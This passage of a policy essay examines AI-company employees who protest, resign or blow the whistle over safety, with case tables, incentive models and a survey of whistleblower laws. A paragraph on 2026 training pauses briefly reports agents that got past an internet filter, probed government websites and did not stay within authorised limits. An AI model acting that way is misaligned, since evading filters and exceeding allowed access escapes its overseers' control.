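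The size of the audience seems to depend little on what an employee says. Leike's and Coxon's messages were similar, but Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, more than 16 times the figure for Leike's. Sharma's announcement got about 1 million in its first 48 hours. Lichtenberg suggests that public anger about data centres had prepared people to listen to Coxon, and that posts can also spread because others are already sharing them. An employee deciding whether to speak therefore cannot predict how much public attention she will get.

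### A letter that employers supported

In July 2026, shortly after the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support tools for deliberately controlling the pace of AI development. By September it had more than 1,300 signatures, according to Nolan. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reports that the signatories said society might need more time to develop safeguards and strengthen oversight, but that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone.

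The letter offered an answer to the replacement argument, because no competitor would be left to carry on the work if a government could slow every company at once.

Signing a letter with many others is also less risky for each employee than speaking alone. Suppose an employer plans to punish five signatories, and each person punished would suffer a loss of 20 in the units of the earlier inequality. If ten people sign and the employer chooses at random, each has an even chance of punishment and an expected loss of 10. If 1,100 sign, the chance falls below half of one per cent, and the expected loss falls to about 0.09. Colleagues are probably less cold to signatories too, because many of them have also signed.

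The first signatures on a letter are the hardest to get. The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed this kind of problem in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In a group of 100 employees, suppose one will sign whatever the others do, another will sign once one person has, a third once two have, and so on up to 99. All of them end up signing. But if the employee who needed one earlier signature needed two instead, the letter would end with a single name, even though nobody else's views had changed. Many employees may therefore agree with a letter that few have signed. Organisers can avoid the problem by keeping names secret until enough people have signed.

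OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, so their employees could sign it without having to choose between their conscience and their employer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another of its founders, Jared Kaplan, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's AI laboratory. In some teams, employees may have found it more awkward not to sign than to sign.

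The signatures are still good evidence that concern is widespread, but weak evidence of what people would sacrifice for it. An employee can sign and keep training more powerful models without contradicting herself, since the letter calls for a general slowdown and not for individual refusals. In the OpenAI letter of November 2023, by contrast, employees threatened to leave if their demands were not met.

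The letter may still help later. An engineer who wants to delay a release can now remind her manager that the company's own leaders asked for more time. Objecting is easier, and L is lower, for anyone who can present the objection as taking the company at its word.

### Whether the work stopped

The table separates what these people did with their own jobs from what their companies did.

| Episode | Change in the person's own work | Known effect on the company's work |
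|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | He moved his safety research to Anthropic | OpenAI dissolved his team |
| *A Right to Warn*, June 2024 | None from signing | None |
| Sharma, February 2026 | He left to study poetry | None |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | None from signing | Possibly some influence on later pauses |
| Coxon, September 2026 | He stopped training models | None |
| Hubinger and Marks, September 2026 | They continued their safety research | None |
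| Engels and Chughtai, September 2026 | Both left Google DeepMind to work on AI risk elsewhere | None |
| Robinson, October 2026 | He stopped writing launch reports | None, though OpenAI had already paused some training |

Managers at the companies did order some work to stop in these months. After the summer's break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding them. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

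A broader pause followed in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an AI agent in a training run got past a filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with tests and other uses in which they operate software tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

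There is little evidence that pressure from staff caused these decisions. Just after describing the employees' letter, Nolan writes that the companies acted "partly in response", but she also says that they paused to investigate the incidents. The timing fits the incidents better than it fits staff pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced their August pauses before Coxon resigned, so his post cannot have caused them. OpenAI's September pause came more than two weeks after his post but within days of the agent's escape. Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace came out four days after Coxon's post, and Anthropic promised to bring in outside evaluators, but Amodei had already signed the July letter. Resignations may have made these steps easier without causing them.

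Employees must have played some part in the pauses, because somebody had to notice what the agents were doing, judge it serious and tell a manager who could stop the run. Speaking up in this way is also a form of restraint, and it may have prevented more harm than any of the resignations. The public seldom hears who spoke up, as is the case with other dangers that engineers get fixed quietly.

An incident also removes several obstacles to acting on a general fear. Nobody can dispute that it happened, the company knows which system was responsible, and an injured outsider may sue. A manager who continues regardless can expect blame if it happens again. Robinson objected that pausing after an incident is too late, because a company that pauses after each failure is still learning by trial and error. His comparison with nuclear plants makes sense only if some failures would leave nobody able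 to pause afterwards.

The pauses were also short or partial. According to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave them reason to avoid another embarrassing incident but also to keep developing new products.

### Counting the people who left

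The employees who resigned in protest are a tiny minority. Five of the people described here left in 2026: Sharma, Coxon, Engels, Chughtai and Robinson. By September, about 1,300 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together employ thousands of people. Even if the total were only 5,000, these five would be one in a thousand.

A much higher proportion of safety staff have left. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that about 30 people at the company had once worked on the safety of very advanced AI and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. Fourteen departures would be less than 2 per cent of the roughly 770 employees OpenAI had in late 2023, but nearly half of the safety group. Kokotajlo thought people had been giving up individually rather than planning to leave together. Some may have left for better jobs or because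 of the upheaval at the company, rather than in protest. But a company can lose much of its internal criticism while its total staff hardly changes, and those who stay may be less inclined to object.

Neither figure includes people who refused quietly, and nobody knows how many of them there are. A researcher may ask to move from training to safety, or tell a recruiter that she isn't interested. An engineer may insist on another month of tests and get it. Engels explained his decision three weeks after he left, and if he hadn't, his departure would have looked like an ordinary change of job.

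Employees who stay silent may equally have seen a danger and done nothing about it. Public statements cannot show which group is larger, and exit interviews may not help much if employees are wary of offending a former employer. Companies could keep better records by counting how often staff decline a project or delay a release on safety grounds and letting an outside body check the figures. If a company's leaders say that its products might kill everyone, but it records no such cases, that would be worth investigating.

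## What speaking up costs an AI employee, and what protection changes

Employees are more likely to speak up if they feel guiltier about staying silent or have less to lose by speaking. They have the most to lose from whistleblowing, which means disclosing wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside the organisation or outside. Whistleblowers risk retaliation, which is harm done to them by employers or colleagues because they reported or objected. In the earlier inequality, retaliation raises L, what an employee loses by breaking ranks, and whistleblower protection is meant to lower it.

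### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

Beri and Baker picked their 30 cases at random from two lists of well-known whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Acted at least partly for moral reasons | At least 87% |
| Also held a grudge | At least 33% |
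| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |
| Feared losing social standing | 47–77% |
| Feared retaliation | 43–83% |
| Doubted that anyone would act on the report | 40–83% |

The lower figure in each range counts only cases with clear evidence, and the upper figure adds the unclear cases. The most common retaliation was harassment and unjust dismissal, and four people received death threats. Erin Brockovich was one of the few who gained. She received $2.5 million after exposing a polluting utility company, but she had never worked for it.

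A moral motive is not necessarily guilt. Only 20 to 33 per cent of these people had taken part in the wrongdoing themselves. The others may have expected to feel guilty if they kept quiet, but they may also have been angry or worried about the victims.

Half of these whistleblowers first told someone inside the organisation. By their last report, at least 83 per cent had gone to an outsider. So a company that ignores an internal report may later face a public one, which gives it a selfish reason to listen.

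### The people who kept quiet

Everyone in the sample reported, so the sample cannot show how often guilt leads people to report. Suppose 1,000 employees discover a serious danger and 30 report it, 26 of them for moral reasons (87 per cent, as in the sample). If 800 of the 1,000 would feel guilty about staying silent, only about 3 per cent of those 800 reported, but if just 40 would feel guilty, 65 per cent of them reported. A sample of the 30 who reported would show the same 87 per cent in both cases.

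Retaliation is probably less common after ordinary reports than in this sample, because the sample favours famous cases and a dismissal is more likely to make the news than a problem that is quietly fixed. However, the sample may also leave out people whose employers frightened them into silence.

Beri and Baker acknowledge these limits. They recorded what they could about colleagues who had stayed silent, and compared several accounts of each whistleblower's motives, because whistleblowers have a reason to present themselves as selfless. They also cite a 2010 study of 26 people who had reported drug companies. The participants named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, although American law entitled them to a share of any money the government recovered. Half had suffered stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia.

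### Shares and promises of silence

AI companies pay many employees partly in shares that vest, or become fully earned, over time. This gives the companies an unusual hold over those employees. According to The Information, journalists revealed in May 2024 that OpenAI had required departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement or lose even their vested shares. Unlike a confidentiality agreement, which protects a company's secrets, a non-disparagement agreement can forbid any criticism, even criticism based entirely on public information.

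According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he resigned, although nearly $2 million was at stake. The company backed down after the press coverage. Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* reports that Sam Altman said he was "genuinely embarrassed" by the provision.

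Such an agreement can also make an employee feel guilty about speaking up. Vanberg's experiments suggested that people keep their own promises even when nobody's expectations depend on it. Someone who has promised not to criticise OpenAI may later feel guilty about keeping quiet, but she would also feel guilty about breaking her word. Because Kokotajlo refused the agreement, he had no such promise to feel guilty about breaking.

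OpenAI has since told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, that its employment and exit agreements contain no non-disparagement clauses, except where the employee and the company have agreed not to criticise each other. Jacob Hilton, a former employee quoted in InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the change but warned that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages". Employees who lose their jobs also generally lose the shares they have not yet earned.

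Confidentiality is the harder problem, because companies have good reasons for it. OpenAI (2026) still forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and cites its technology's importance to national security. But the best evidence that a particular model is dangerous is often secret. Jacob Coxon could announce that he feared for humanity's future without revealing anything about Anthropic's practices. An employee who wanted to convince a sceptic might need to publish a test result, for which the company could sue her.

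### Dismissals with two explanations

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. Sayidali and colleagues say she had objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about children's safety only weeks before. OpenAI said that her dismissal had nothing to do with this and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, add that it is almost impossible for anyone in her position to prove retaliation. The timing alone does not prove it. OpenAI's denial does not rule it out either, because a company would probably issue much the same statement whether its reason for dismissing a critic was sound or invented.

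Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three more safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, whom it suspected of leaking information about the design of its models to an outside safety researcher. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their messages to the researcher to disappear. All three deny sharing confidential information, and the researcher denies being the source of a leak to the press.

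Balesni and Korbak had both helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for outside investigators from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Wang said the reason she heard was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, she had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

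OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and not only in their dealings with outside evaluators. Its statement, printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), refers to a "significant breach of trust" that the researchers' letter does not mention. The company also said it agreed with their safety recommendations and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

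Some evidence supports OpenAI's claim that it tolerates criticism. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. But staff cannot check whether the company acted fairly, because it keeps most of the details private. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody has measured the effect. Still, an employee who hears both accounts could reasonably conclude that she may criticise the company in public but should be careful about discussing her work with an outside expert.

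### What the companies' policies cover

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which took effect in January, separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct includes breaking the law or company policy. A safety concern can be any sincere belief that the company's technology could harm customers or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. The policy prohibits retaliation for raising either, and its definition of retaliation includes deliberately isolating someone, so on paper it covers some of the coldness whistleblowers face from colleagues.

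OpenAI handles the two kinds of report differently. It aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two working days and then investigates it. For a safety concern, its compliance team asks whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and may pass the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. OpenAI sets no deadline for safety concerns and does not formally investigate them.

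Challenger shows why this difference matters, because the policy would have allowed either of two results. Thiokol's managers were entitled to overrule their engineers, so a reviewer who asked only whether the right people had decided might have found nothing wrong. If the reviewer had also asked what those people knew, they might have noticed that NASA's top officials had heard nothing about the cold, and passed the warning on.

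The policy also protects people who refuse to take part in misconduct, but it does not clearly protect an engineer who refuses a lawful task that she thinks is unsafe. She may raise her concern without fear of retaliation, but if the company hears her out and tells her to continue, the policy gives her no right to stop.

Staff may report to government bodies without telling OpenAI first, but METR is not a government body. The policy encourages employees to speak up, but it also lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels as examples of misconduct, and the company could use these rules against employees who speak to outside evaluators. Korbak has asked companies to write clear rules on how staff may talk to auditors, which would help honest employees whichever side is right about his own case.

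The Future of Life Institute asked companies about their policies and published replies from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. One of the five declined to answer the questions about whistleblowing. Three of the other four said their whistleblowing policies covered credible safety concerns, including loss of control over an AI system, even if the conduct might not break a specific company policy. The fourth listed only violations of the law. All four said they protected people who reported in good faith but were mistaken, though two had no deadlines for dealing with a report.

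These are the companies' descriptions of themselves. When asked about staff who go to outside parties, such as journalists or civil-society groups, OpenAI claimed full protection, but the note it attached mentions only government agencies.

Protection also depends on where someone works. OpenAI's general policy applies to people who currently work for the company or provide services to it. An appendix for the European Union, where the law requires more, also covers former employees, job applicants, suppliers and people who help a whistleblower. A researcher who resigned from OpenAI's Dublin office could therefore rely on protections that the policy does not offer to a colleague who resigned in San Francisco.

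### Whether staff trust the channels

A good whistleblowing policy can't restrain unsafe work if staff have never read it. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that many current and former staff interviewed from leading AI companies did not know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system. It also notes that none of the big AI companies published figures on how well their systems worked, although companies in other industries do. Such figures might show how many concerns staff raised, how many led to a change, and how many of those who raised them were still employed a year later.

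One reason for distrust is that internal reporting channels aren't independent of the company. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI's earlier policy because reports went through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company if the dispute went to court. The compliance team now manages the anonymous reporting line, but that team still works for OpenAI.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit founded in Berlin, is surveying staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta about what stops them from speaking up and how their companies handle concerns. Respondents need not name their employer, and AIWI advises them not to answer on a work device. It has promised a report but has not yet published any results that could replace the interviews. Even when it does, the respondents will be people who chose to take part,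 and staff who distrust their employers may be keener than others to answer or too wary to do so.

Anonymity may protect a whistleblower less in AI than in a large government department. If only six people have seen a test result, an anonymous report about it leaves six suspects. Only 13 per cent of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied sought anonymity, but lists of famous whistleblowers include few anonymous ones. Some whistleblowers may have chosen to be named because an employer who dismisses a publicly known whistleblower invites suspicion of retaliation.

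### Dangers that break no law

Sayidali and colleagues write that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help the employees who signed *A Right to Warn* in 2024, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Volkswagen's engineers could have reported a crime, since their software broke pollution law, but an engineer who thinks a lawful AI model is too dangerous to release has no violation to report.

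LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) explains that California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations of the law to a government agency or inside their company. That leaves out employees who report dangers that break no law. LawAI, a research institute, suggested also protecting anyone who reasonably believes that she is disclosing a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", a phrase from the law that covers federal employees.

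California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies a similar test to developers of the most powerful models. It protects staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or a manager, even if the company has broken no rule. But the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, such as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The medical chatbot in the earlier example, which gave dangerous advice once in 500 answers, would probably not qualify, even if it eventually harmed more than 50 children in separate incidents.

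Critics also say that SB 53 protects too few people, because this protection applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It would probably not cover an engineer who trains models, as Coxon did, or a contractor. Limiting protection to specialists may reduce mistaken reports, but other people sometimes notice dangers too. At General Motors, an outsider working on a lawsuit found what the company's own investigators had missed.

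The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger that its AI may pose to the public.

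| Who reports what | California now | Federal bill, if passed |
|---|---|---|
| A training engineer tells the authorities that her company broke SB 53 | Protected by the general law | Unclear |
| A safety evaluator tells them about a lawful but catastrophic danger | Protected by SB 53 | Probably protected |
| A training engineer tells them about the same danger | Probably not protected | Probably protected |
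| Either of them gives secret details to a journalist | Not protected | Not protected |

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. He tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November. It will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January. As Lau and colleagues report, Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and seem eager to investigate technology companies, so a new version may have a better chance, though they may not make it a priority.

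States may not fill the gap. A Utah bill would have given whistleblowers at AI companies a right to sue. It passed a committee without opposition, then died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that a federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with national rules. The provisions that override state law cover transparency, audits and incident reporting, so California's protection against retaliation might survive. But once the state's transparency rules ceased to apply, employees could no longer report breaches of them.

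European law protects more kinds of people and lets them go to the press in limited circumstances, for example if the authorities failed to act in time or if the person reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, explicit protection for reports under the EU's AI Act began in August 2026, and the EU's AI Office has had an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. The rules mainly concern breaches of the law, but they define a breach to include conduct that defeats a rule's purpose without strictly violating it. That could help an employee whose company has found a loophole, but not one who fears a danger that no rule addresses.

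None of these laws is well suited to reports of a feared future catastrophe, because an official who received one might not know which company to investigate.

### How much a right to sue is worth

Suppose a researcher thinks she would have a 30 per cent chance of being dismissed if she reported a danger, and that dismissal would cost her $2 million in future pay and shares. Her expected loss from reporting is $600,000. If she could sue and had a 40 per cent chance of recovering everything, her expected loss would fall to $360,000, before legal fees and perhaps years of waiting. Even with the right to sue, only someone with a strong conscience would report the danger.

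Shifting part of the burden of proof to the company could reduce the loss further. Under SB 53, an employee must show that her report contributed to the action against her. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons unrelated to her report. This suits cases like the disputed dismissals at OpenAI, because the company holds most of the evidence about why it acted. If the rule raised the researcher's chance of winning to 70 per cent, her expected loss would be $180,000.

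This kind of protection reduces what an employee has to sacrifice to report a danger. It does not replace conscience, because it gives her no reason to report a danger she doesn't care about. It also cannot stop her colleagues from treating her coldly or keep her from feeling guilty towards them.

### Rewards for reporting

A government can also pay whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them between 10 and 30 per cent of large penalties that result from their information. Beri and Baker recommend similar rewards for AI, possibly at a higher rate because whistleblowers may give up very well-paid careers. The reward must be smaller than the penalty, or an employee and her company could agree to break the law, collect the reward and share the profit.

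One objection to paying for reports is that money attracts false ones. The commission received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people. Beri and Baker reply that false tips do little harm if officials reject them, but officials need enough staff to read every tip.

Another objection is that payment can crowd out conscience, so that people who would have reported because it was right come to see reporting as a way to earn money. The weak fines in Tenbrunsel and Messick's pollution experiment seem to have had a similar effect, turning a moral choice into a business decision. In the earlier example, the engineer in a firm faced pressures of 9 in favour of the unsafe work and 2.7 against it, including 2.5 from guilt. If reporting involves the same pressures and she thinks she has a one in ten chance of a reward, the reward would have to be worth more than 63 to change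 her mind, or more than 88 if being paid removed all her guilt. A reward worth 10 would add only 1 to the pressure against the work and could remove 2.5, so it might be worse than offering nothing.

Experiments give some support to both sides. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) studied people who could report law-breaking that benefited a firm at the public's expense. Rewards made them significantly more likely to report and did not substantially crowd out the influence of other people's approval or disapproval. Public judgement encouraged reporting when people understood the harm that the law-breaking did, and discouraged it when they understood less. Feldman and Lobel (2010) surveyed more than 2,000 employees about hypothetical cases and found that offering money could sometimes reduce reporting. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review by Wallmeier, which found that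 rewards generally increase reporting but that the evidence conflicts on whether they crowd out other motives. Beri and Baker conclude that the benefits of rewards probably outweigh the drawbacks.

The size of the reward matters particularly for AI staff. SB 53 offers no reward, and its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A reward of 30 per cent of that penalty would be $300,000, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo put at risk.

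Offering whistleblowers a share of the penalty also fails when the danger is lawful, because there is no penalty. A foundation or professional society could instead offer a prize for warnings that proved well founded, as American scientists did when they honoured Boisjoly. Kaplow and Shavell's model suggests that praise is most useful where few people can be brought to do the right thing, which may well describe employees who risk millions of dollars to report a danger that no law forbids. But employees could not rely on a prize awarded years later to cover their living costs, and where no disaster had followed, the judges would first have to decide whether the danger had been real.
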